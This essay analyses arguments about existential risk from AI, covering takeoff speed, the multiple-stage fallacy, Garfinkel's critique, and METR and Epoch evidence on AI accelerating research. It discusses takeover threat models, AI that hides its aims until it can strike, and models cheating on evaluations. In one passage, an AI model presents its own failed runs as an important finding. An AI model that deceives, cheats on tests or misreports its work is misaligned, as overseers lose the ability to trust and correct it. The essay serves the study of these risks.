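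An uncertain reader should therefore not average the reviewers' answers stage by stage. Suppose one expert gives each of six stages a 40 percent chance, another gives each 90 percent, and the reader has no idea which to trust. Multiplying the stages gives 0.4 percent for the first expert and 53 percent for the second, so the reader should be at about 27 percent. Averaging the experts' answers first gives 65 percent for each stage and a total of less than 8 percent. That total is too low because it ignores that if the second expert is right about the first three stages, that expert is probably right about the rest.

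Harms was arguing against Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent. He gave a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents and a 70 percent chance that ordinary training makes them safe. If ordinary training fails, he gave better methods a 70 percent chance of working. If those fail too, he gave a 60 percent chance that a frightening near miss leads people to shut the AI down. If they don't, he gave a 20 percent chance that the AI still could not defeat humanity. Disaster happens only if none of these five things prevents it, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8.

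Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple stage fallacy and said he had avoided it by estimating each stage on the assumption that the earlier protections had failed. Harms replies that saying this doesn't mean he did it. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, alignment is harder than the blogger expected, so the better methods are more likely to fail too. Suppose their chance of failing in that world is 60 percent instead of 30, and the chance that people fail to shut the AI down is 70 percent instead of 40. The total then rises from 2.6 to about 9 percent, even with the blogger's first two figures unchanged.

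Harms also names routes that the five stages leave out. Somebody might use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, one rogue system might hold humanity hostage with a terrible weapon even if most AIs were well behaved, or people might gradually lose their influence. Bentham's Bulldog had considered misuse separately and given it 8 percent, so his implied total is between 10 and 11 percent, about four times his figure for misaligned AI alone. This supports the disjunctive view better than any of the invented examples, because it comes from someone who considers himself an optimist.

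The fallacy can also make a disaster look too likely. Harms describes a person who gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving AI in each year of the next century, because 99 percent feels reasonable, and so arrives at a 63 percent chance of doom. He uses the example to warn against guessing stage by stage. The warning also applies to Soares's fifteen requirements and to any long list of routes at 5 percent each. It is easy to assign 5 percent to something one knows little about, and ten such guesses combine to give a 40 percent chance of disaster.

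### Which routes people consider most likely

In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to have caused it. The scenarios included a takeover by a single superintelligence, the two parts of Christiano's account, war and misuse. The researchers disagreed considerably about which was most likely, which shows that concern about AI risk did not depend on one scenario even then. Because the question assumed that a catastrophe had happened, the answers don't show how large the risk was.

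Barak's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes five overlapping kinds of very bad outcome: catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, a few people seizing power, a worldwide shift toward authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many lesser problems combine. Barak guesses that if things go badly, the hot mess will be the reason.

He imagines a series of events in which only the last is catastrophic. Job losses turn the public against AI and slow the construction of data centers. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government panics and restricts new models to laboratories and national security work. China starts a secret program of its own. Each side fears the other until one believes it has a brief advantage and strikes first.

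Barak nevertheless thinks things will more likely than not turn out very well. He expects AI to help cyber defenders more than attackers, and he thinks today's models fail in ways related to their assigned task, rather than by secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. So someone can believe there are many routes to catastrophe without thinking catastrophe is likely overall. The bad outcomes he considers also include some that may not be existential catastrophes, such as a world dominated by authoritarian states, which might recover in a century or two.

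Because the five kinds overlap, adding their probabilities would count some futures twice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) avoids this by dividing existential outcomes into two groups that cannot overlap: those that involve a civilization-scale catastrophe and those that do not, such as gradual and permanent disempowerment. The probabilities of the two groups can be added without any assumption about independence. For example, if the chance of such a catastrophe is 20 percent, and 15 percent of those catastrophes would be existential, the first group contributes 3 percent. If the chance of an existential outcome in the other 80 percent of futures is 5 percent, the second group contributes 4 percent, and the total is 7 percent.

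Measures that reduce the risk from one route can also increase the risk from another, and can even raise the total. Barak points out that restricting the best AI to governments and trusted companies would make misuse harder but would help a small group seize power. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the same system and destroys humanity.

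## The view that the gradual stories are new and weaker arguments

People proposed some routes to AI catastrophe much later than others, and critics think that counts against the later ones. In the critics' view, people who worried about AI lost confidence that its abilities would jump suddenly, kept worrying, and then found other reasons to worry.

Adamczewski (2019) traced the change in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* while working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He wrote that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, treats misalignment as the source of the danger, assumes that one system's abilities will jump suddenly, and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. Later arguments drop at least one of these three claims. Christiano and Katja Grace of AI Impacts still focus on misalignment but don't assume a sudden jump. Others worry that people will misuse AI, that AI will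 make war between great powers more likely, or that competition will wear away what people value.

Adamczewski found that most of the newer arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's and reached milder conclusions. Christiano and Grace seemed undecided whether the harms they described would be existential, and Adamczewski thought misuse, war and competition rarely would be.

### What the jump supported

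Several other parts of Bostrom's case depend on the jump, so dropping it may not strengthen the case for AI risk, even though an argument with fewer assumptions usually has fewer ways to be wrong.

One is the single dominant system. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, an AI has to be far ahead of every other AI, which is unlikely if rivals are building similar ones. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay noted that the gradual stories need only a large gap between AIs and people, which could be enormous even if a thousand AIs were evenly matched. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher at the institute, agrees that rivalry among badly misaligned AIs would not protect anyone. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online question-and-answer session from 2020, he compares people to endangered gorillas, who shouldn't count on wars between human communities to keep them safe. So the case for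 AI risk is not much weaker if no single AI dominates.

The classic argument loses more force if AIs cannot hide their aims until they are ready to strike. In a 2020 interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris), Garfinkel said that if training tends to produce deceptive systems, people should catch clumsy ones long before any system can destroy the world. He mentioned a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be handling the object. If each deceptive system has a 90 percent chance of escaping notice, people will probably miss a single one, but they will almost certainly catch at least one of fifty if the chances are independent. The chances are not independent if all fifty hold back for the same reason, such as knowing that they can't yet win, which is what defenders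 of the treacherous turn expect.

The jump also explains why people would get only one attempt at alignment. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on gradual progress, argues that systems of intermediate ability probably allow several. People might align a system about as capable as themselves, then try to preserve that alignment as they train its successors. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of working, the chance of total failure falls from 70 percent with one attempt to about 17 percent with five independent attempts. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes a similar complaint from a critic, Boaz Barak, that defenders of the sudden story implicitly assume a sharp threshold between superintelligent AI and everything before it.

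Anyone who no longer assumes a sudden jump in AI capabilities therefore needs new reasons to think that people would miss the deception, or would see it and fail to correct it.

### Garfinkel's objections to both sets of arguments

Garfinkel became interested in AI risk through *Superintelligence*, which he found convincing. By the time he gave his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, he had doubts. Apart from Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky's essays and a handful of shorter pieces, he could find very little writing arguing that AI posed a risk of existential accident, and hardly any detailed criticism of those arguments. Most of the arguments also predated the rise of deep learning, the method behind modern AI.

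Garfinkel made three main objections in the interview. The classic argument starts from a scenario he called a "brain in a box", in which AI has barely changed the world and then, within perhaps a month or even a day, someone has a system about as capable as a person at everything. He thought AI would more likely learn human tasks a few at a time. By the time one system could do them all, other systems would already be far better than people at most of them. He put the chance of a very large jump below 10 percent, though he called the number somewhat made up.

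He also argued that developers shape an AI's goals and its abilities together. If they reward a cleaning robot only for removing dust, it will rip up cushions to find more, and they will notice long before it could threaten anyone. So developers have to solve part of the alignment problem to make a robot that people want in their homes.

Third, he criticized the claim that AI will probably seek power because most possible goals would lead it to do so. He pointed out that most possible arrangements of an airplane's windows leave at least one open, but nobody expects to board such a plane. Neither engineers nor AI developers choose designs at random.

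The objection about goals and abilities has held up worst. One participant in the 2020 discussion replied that the language model GPT-3 looked more like a system that gains its abilities first and its goals later. Companies still train language models on huge amounts of text before teaching them to behave as assistants. They also sell models that sometimes cheat, so an AI doesn't need quite the right goals to be worth using.

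Because of these doubts, Garfinkel lowered his estimate of the chance of an existential accident roughly tenfold. In the 2020 discussion he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 0.1 to 1 percent, which he still thought was high enough to justify a lot of work. He compared his position to finding a doubtful assumption and some missing steps in a mathematical proof. The theorem may still be true, and someone may repair the proof, but until then the theorem is unproved.

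Garfinkel had more sympathy for the newer arguments but told Lempel and colleagues that many of them consisted of "a couple of blog posts". His example was an exchange about *What failure looks like*. The economist Robin Hanson had answered that Christiano was describing a familiar problem, in which someone hires a person whose interests differ from their own. Hanson said that nothing in the research on that problem suggests it gets worse when the hired person is smarter. Christiano replied, and the debate fizzled out. Garfinkel thought it deserved much more work if people were going to change careers over it. Hanson's point is a good one about mechanics and doctors, but it may not apply to AI, because courts and competitors can restrain even a very clever mechanic and might not be able to restrain an AI.

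The complaint that the arguments are thin was fair in 2020 but is less fair now. Carlsmith's report and the paper on gradual disempowerment explain their reasoning in enough detail for critics to say which step they reject, though the extra detail doesn't make the arguments true.

### Would people correct a slow failure?

The main objection to the gradual stories is that people would have time to fix the problems. Engineers have strong reasons to keep bridges from falling, and they mostly succeed. Garfinkel admits that warning is not always enough, since governments have long known about climate change and have not dealt with it adequately. But he thinks governments are still much better off than if the climate had changed overnight.

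The commenter who distinguished the two gaps was not satisfied with this. Early faults might be obvious but still hard to fix, and people could keep using a flawed system because it was "aligned enough" to be worth having. The commenter did expect people to cope in the end, but mostly out of a general faith in humanity, without any specific account of how they would.

An invented example shows how an AI's usefulness can discourage repair. A company's AI earns $100 million a year and causes accidents that cost $5 million a year, so nobody wants to switch it off. Rebuilding it to remove the underlying fault would cost $40 million, which is worthwhile if the company plans to use the system for ten years, because the accidents would cost $50 million. Then engineers find a $1 million patch that prevents four-fifths of the accidents. The rest will cost only $10 million over the ten years, so rebuilding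 no longer pays. Each decision is sensible, but the fault remains when the company trains a more powerful system.

Small repairs can thus remove the warnings that would have prompted a large one, as Christiano feared. Larger accidents might not produce agreement either. Another commenter on Adamczewski's essay imagined years or even decades of worsening accidents and bitter argument about them. In this scenario, some countries ban the research while others speed it up, hoping that smarter systems will help solve the problem. The commenter was fairly confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough, but less confident about faster ones.

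Some developers already plan to rely on trial and error. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a plan to look for signs of misalignment, correct the cause and repeat until no signs remain, then keep monitoring after release. They thought it fairly likely that a few rounds would be enough. If the same failures kept returning, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment looked so hard. But a lack of warning signs, like a low cheating rate, might only mean that the tests no longer find the fault.

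Much depends on whether safety methods that work on one generation of AI also work on the next. Garfinkel would be surprised if they didn't carry over at all while abilities grew smoothly. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that parts of alignment have proved easier than researchers feared. But it also quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who said the work was still "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman. Smooth progress gives people more chances to improve their methods, but they could still lose the ability to check whether those methods are working.

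*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses a popular version of the objection, that people will have several chances to stop. On this view, they could decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of the power and chips it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, keep the AI away from weapons, or switch it off. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice the danger and turn the computers off.

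Swoboda and colleagues think that most of these checkpoints come too late, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself. They find deciding not to build one more promising, but this requires people to recognize the danger in advance and agree to stop. New abilities have often surprised developers, and when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

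Their answer on the later checkpoints assumes that the AI is already superintelligent. In a gradual takeoff, people would face many of these choices while AI was much weaker, and could still keep it away from weapons. Their doubts about recognition and agreement apply at any takeoff speed, and matter more than the number of checkpoints. If people had an independent 50 percent chance of stopping at each of five checkpoints, they would miss all five only about 3 percent of the time. But if there were also a 20 percent chance that they never agreed there was a danger, and so never stopped, the chance of missing all five would be more than 22 percent.

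A slow failure is therefore easier to survive than a sudden one, but people might still not correct it. The gradual stories are most convincing when they explain why people would leave a visible fault in place, instead of assuming that nobody would act.

### What a change of argument shows

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel warned about "justification drift". If a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing, he said, that should work like a "check engine" light, because people may be trying to justify what they already believe. Some skeptics go further and argue that if the old arguments had been sound, later writers would have refined them instead of replacing them.

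But a new argument doesn't by itself count against an old one. A doctor who finds a second reason to give up smoking has not cast doubt on the first. A growing field will produce new arguments whether or not its old ones were right. Suppose new arguments had a 60 percent chance of appearing if the classic case was sound and a 90 percent chance if it was not. Someone who was 50 percent confident in the classic case should then drop to 40 percent. That drop is small, and the faults Garfinkel found in the classic case matter far more.

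The people making the arguments may also have changed. In the 2020 discussion, Max Daniel told Garfinkel that most people he knew had kept roughly the same views since 2017. He thought younger researchers with a background in machine learning had joined the field and tended to side with Christiano. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers Daniel named, replied that none of them had come from machine learning. Shah suspected that they had all moved into it because they disagreed with the approach of Yudkowsky's institute. If he is right, the change came partly from disagreement with the older approach, not just from who happened to be recruited.

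Garfinkel felt that "something went wrong, epistemically", though he wasn't sure what. New evidence could not fully explain the shift, because people could have made many of the arguments for gradual progress a decade earlier, and some had. On one slide, he warned that a community slow to notice problems in its old arguments might also misjudge its new ones. Wei Dai objected that he and others had pointed out such problems at the time, and Garfinkel replied that he had not meant to deny this.

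A kinder explanation is that the old arguments were right in the abstract, but people applied them too literally. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* accepts that people should have become less confident in a sudden jump, but holds that many of Yudkowsky's early arguments were not mistaken. AI that improves AI may well bring very fast progress eventually, even if no single system suddenly pulls ahead. Likewise, Garfinkel accepts that a very capable AI could in principle have almost any goal, but argues that this doesn't show which goals developers will give it.

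This explanation fits some of the newer stories better than others. Christiano's influence-seeking systems closely resemble Bostrom's treacherous AI. Gradual disempowerment, which doesn't depend on misalignment, draws much less on the classic case, so the strengths and weaknesses of that case affect it less.

Garfinkel became less concerned about AI risk overall. His concern about other dangers from AI grew as his concern about accidents fell, but not by enough to make up the difference.

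Suppose someone had given misalignment a 50 percent chance, a sudden jump a 40 percent chance, and a misaligned AI a 75 percent chance of taking over permanently after such a jump. Multiplying these gives a 15 percent chance of permanent takeover by this route. If they now rule out the jump and turn to Christiano's story, they can keep the first figure, because that story also needs misalignment, but they have to replace the other two. They might give people a 20 percent chance of failing to correct the AI over many years, and give that failure a 50 percent chance of becoming permanent. The gradual route then gets 5 percent. To raise it to 15 percent, they would have to triple their estimate of the chance that people permanently fail to correct a slow problem, when all they have learned is that a fast one won't happen.

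## Whether AI progress has been sudden or gradual so far

People who argue about takeoff use "fast" for four different things: a jump in what AI can do, an acceleration of AI research, a surge in economic output, and a long lead for one project over its rivals. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, research could speed up tenfold inside a few laboratories while the economy kept growing at 3 percent a year.

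Yudkowsky and Christiano expect different things on each count, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a third view. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it like a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan updated that position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

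| | Sudden takeover | Gradual takeoff | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A jump past human level | Weaker versions of each ability come first | Fast gains on tasks that are easy to check, slower gains elsewhere |
| AI research | Runs away once AI can do nearly all of it | Speeds up steadily as AI does more of it | May speed up, but open-ended research holds it back |
| Economy | Ordinary growth until the takeover | Clear acceleration years beforehand | Change at the speed of people and organizations |
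| Leads | One project pulls far ahead | Rivals stay close | Very capable models stay widely available |

### Test scores and task lengths

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 percent for a model from early 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 88 percent by June. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent.

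Part of the jump from 38 to 88 came from corrections to the test. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that in June Epoch AI corrected errors it had found in 42 percent of the problems, and scores rose across the board.

Test scores can jump even when ability rises steadily. Suppose every problem on a test requires between 50 and 54 points of some skill, and AI starts at zero and gains 4 points a year. It scores nothing for more than twelve years, then goes from 0 to 100 percent in one. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale that measures AI ability in equal units, as a thermometer does for temperature. Whether progress looks sudden therefore depends partly on what people choose to measure.

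How sudden progress looks can also depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it carried forward only notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9 percent when the software preserved its earlier reasoning. The model also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. The gap between the two scores comes from how the software handled memory.

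To measure AI ability, METR times skilled people on tasks, usually in programming, and estimates how long a task can be before an AI fails half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts that length at about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. Going from two hours to forty takes a little over four doublings, so the models made that gain in a little over a year without any single enormous leap.

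The pace has increased, though. A doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year, whereas *METR Time Horizons* estimates that growth before 2024 was about threefold a year. It predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing power, but no slowdown had appeared by November 2026.

These lengths are less exact than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. A steadily improving AI would therefore seem to improve suddenly in that range. Recent models are far beyond it, so this effect doesn't explain their latest gains.

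Cheating also makes a model's time horizon hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the model's time horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. At the current pace, time horizons would take more than sixteen months to grow from the lowest figure to the highest.

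AI progress on tasks whose results a computer can check has been very fast, and probably faster each year, but mostly continuous. That fits Christiano's expectations better than a scenario in which AI stays unimpressive until shortly before it takes over.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence on research speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

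Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the 1.9 and 80 percent figures are right, Anthropic's progress would still be about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

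*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious obstacle to more acceleration over the next year. But outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly said the speed-up was less than twofold, but said in a private version of the same document that a higher figure was plausible.

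If overall progress has doubled, AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve through better software and more computing power for training. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one, software must contribute three to double the total from two units to four.

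Better software needs both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments doesn't change, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of the researchers' speed. Tripling it requires researchers to work nine times as fast. Cotra's range at this stage is four to nine times. She raises it to perhaps ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

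She notes that Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve, which is close to her figure but only weak support for it. METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic risk report criticized the company's reliance on a staff survey, partly because previous research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One measured doubling isn't enough to tell whether it will compound. If the pace of progress stays at double the old rate, the next two years will bring four years' worth of progress at that old rate, but if the pace doubles again next year, the second year alone will bring four. METR's assessment makes a runaway loop more plausible than it was when AI had no measurable effect on research, but whether one occurs depends on the return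 to further research, which remains uncertain.

### Work that needs judgment

Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks that are easy to check and open-ended ones. A computer can easily check whether a program runs, but not whether a research question was worth asking. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

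Epoch AI's tests on its own work support them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, using the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The best models met 65 percent of the requirements in October. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

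*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of test scores. Even the best test scores do not yet mean that a model can do this kind of work as well as an employee.

METR found a similar weakness in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

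The gap between AI's ability at easily checked work and at open-ended work may grow even if the delay between them stays constant. Suppose both abilities double every year, and open-ended work is two years behind. If ability at easily checked work goes from 16 to 32 to 64, ability at open-ended work goes from 4 to 8 to 16. The gap grows from 12 to 48, but AI reaches each level at open-ended work two years after reaching it at easily checked work. Kapoor and colleagues' view would be much stronger if progress on open-ended work had stalled, but so far it hasn't.

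Steady improvement can also have sudden practical effects. An employer gains little from AI work that someone has to check and repair, but may hand over the whole task once the work is reliably good enough. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

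Even AI with excellent judgment would face delays outside the laboratory. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. They want people to ask how to speed up the trials safely, instead of assuming that superintelligence will remove such obstacles or that the obstacles should stay. They also think society should prepare to withstand misuse and accidents, because aligning models is only one of several defenses it needs.

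This account is persuasive about why useful technology spreads slowly, but less so about AI research itself, where no regulator has to approve a better algorithm. Yudkowsky accepts much of it, but thinks slow adoption wouldn't protect anyone from a hostile system, which would ignore the laws and habits that slow other AI down.

### Growth and Christiano's doubling test

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, by the government's revised estimate. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Some of the GDP growth came from spending on AI infrastructure, which is a measure of investment in AI and not of how much AI helps the rest of the economy produce.

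The AI companies themselves are growing far faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

By Christiano's test, takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Neither has happened, so the test has no result yet. Even if the whole world grew at America's 4.3 percent, output would take more than sixteen years to double. AI Impacts quotes a companion condition, that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. An eight-year doubling requires growth of about 9 percent a year, so a gradual takeoff in Christiano's sense has not visibly begun.

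A slow takeoff could still happen soon. If world output grew by 3 percent in 2025 and 2026, 30 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2028, it would double over those four years without doubling in any single year. If growth instead jumped from 3 percent one year to 100 percent the next, the takeoff would be fast by this test, even if AI itself had improved smoothly.

A simple model shows when smooth growth in AI would look sudden. Human output stays at 1, and AI's output is added to it. If AI's output triples every year, total output first doubles within a single year when AI's output grows from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI's output grew from about 0.01 to 1 and the total almost doubled, which puts this case on the border between fast and slow takeoff.

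If AI's output grows eightfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces only a sixth as much as humans. Total output has by then risen by less than 17 percent, so the takeoff clearly counts as "fast" under the test. The model is crude, because revenue differs from output and such growth may not last. AI also makes many workers more productive long before it can replace them, so some of the growth would come earlier. Still, AI companies have recently grown fast enough that output figures might provide little warning.

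Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, makes a more basic objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that this could come years before economic growth rises. Automating millions of jobs requires AI that is cheaper than workers, as well as new factories and products, but advising a political faction might take only one brilliant system, even if it costs a million dollars a day. A misaligned AI might not need to seize anything if it could persuade officials to keep ignoring people who want stronger safeguards.

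His historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700, European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but world economic growth did not accelerate much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the comparison and admits that the point of no return could also come after growth accelerates. The example still supports his point that ordinary growth figures are evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but only weak evidence that people have plenty of time to keep it under control.

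Kokotajlo would judge takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: whether smaller failures come first, whether AI systems are diverse, whether people are worried, whether several projects are close together, and how strange the world has become. By most of these signs, progress so far looks gradual. The attack on Hugging Face was a warning, and in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down.

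### How far ahead the leaders are

No company has a large lead among public models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Anthropic's model was ahead in software engineering and OpenAI's in mathematics.

Models that anyone can download are also close behind the best closed models. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from test scores that the best downloadable models trailed by about three months. In October Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

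Even short leads matter, because a project can make more progress in the same amount of time when research speeds up. Public scores also leave out models that companies keep private. The evidence suggests that no project has pulled far ahead so far, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if one company automated its research first and kept the results secret.

### Which kinds of fast takeoff now look likelier

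Garfinkel's "brain in a box" scenario, in which a broadly capable system appears almost from nowhere, has lost the most support, because several companies already sell AI that is very good at some tasks and poor at others. A sudden takeover by one project years ahead of its rivals also looks less likely than it did in 2014. The evidence barely changes the chance that a quite different kind of AI will leap ahead.

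The idea of a fast but continuous takeoff inside AI companies has gained support. AI seems to have sped up research before it could do all of the work itself, as Christiano's argument about partial abilities implied. This speed-up is the beginning of the feedback loop that Yudkowsky feared. In such a takeoff, the economy might look fairly normal until late in the process.

Gradual progress so far does not rule out a sudden acceleration later, because equal steps in automation can have unequal effects. Suppose AI does its share of the researchers' work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The work then goes twice as fast when AI does half of it, five times as fast at 80 percent, ten times at 90 percent, and a hundred times at 99 percent. Cotra's rough estimate of a tenfold speed-up would correspond to 90 percent, where each further percentage point adds far more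 speed than the earlier ones did.

The remaining share is probably the work that AI still does badly, such as choosing what to study and noticing when a result is wrong. If AI cannot learn to do this work, people will continue to limit how fast research moves. If it can, the limit becomes how many experiments the available chips can run, and after years of steady improvement there could be a year when research moves too fast for governments to respond.

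## How the total probability should change when one route loses support

Steady progress has made some kinds of fast takeoff less likely, and later evidence may rule some of them out. How much this should change someone's estimate of the total risk depends on what they have learned. Two people who both start at 30 percent and stop believing in a sudden takeover could reasonably end up at 12.5 and 33 percent. The probabilities in the examples below are invented because nobody has measured the real ones, but the rules that connect them work for any numbers.

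### Ruling out a route

In a hypothetical set of 100 equally likely futures, AI suddenly takes over in 20, and people gradually lose control for good in 10 others. The remaining 70 contain no existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 30 percent.

Suppose someone learns only that a sudden takeover will not happen. They cross out those 20 futures, which leaves 80. Ten of the 80 still end in catastrophe, so the total probability of catastrophe falls to 10/80, or 12.5 percent. The gradual route rises from 10 to 12.5 percent, because the same ten futures are now a larger share of those left. Of the takeover's 20 percentage points, 2.5 go to the gradual route and 17.5 to safety.

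In general, let D be an existential catastrophe from AI, and let A be the route that someone rules out. Every future in A is also in D, so the catastrophes that remain have a probability of P(D) − P(A). Dividing by the probability of everything that remains gives:

P(D given not A) = (P(D) − P(A)) / (1 − P(A))

Ruling out a route lowers the total by P(A) × (1 − P(D)) / (1 − P(A)), where P(A) is the probability of disaster by that route and P(D) is the original total. This amount is never negative, so the total cannot rise if a person learns nothing else, but it can be small. Someone who puts the total at 95 percent, with 60 of those points coming from a sudden takeover, should still be at 87.5 percent after ruling the takeover out. A person as pessimistic as Soares could therefore consistently rule out a major route and stay nearly as worried.

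Evidence usually makes a route less likely without ruling it out. The standard rule for such cases is to change the probability that the evidence bears on and leave the conditional probabilities alone. Steele and Stefánsson trace this rule to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. If the chance of a sudden takeover drops from 20 to 10 percent, the risk in the other futures stays at 12.5 percent, and the new total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.125, or about 21 percent.

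But people seldom learn only that one route has failed. Suppose that in 50 of the 70 safe futures, AI stalls before it can do most human work. Someone watches AI pass that level step by step, with several companies close together, and concludes that no sudden takeover will happen. They have to cross out both the 20 takeovers and the 50 futures in which AI stalled. Of the 30 futures left, 10 are catastrophic, so the total probability of catastrophe has risen from 30 to 33 percent.

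Much of the real evidence for gradual progress is like this. Rising test scores and AI's ability to complete longer tasks count against powerful AI emerging suddenly, but they also show AI getting closer to the abilities that every route requires. Anyone reassured by steady progress also has to consider how capable AI has become.

### When a fast takeoff becomes less likely

A fast takeoff might go well, so learning that there will be no fast takeoff should change the total probability of catastrophe differently from learning that no fast takeoff will end in catastrophe.

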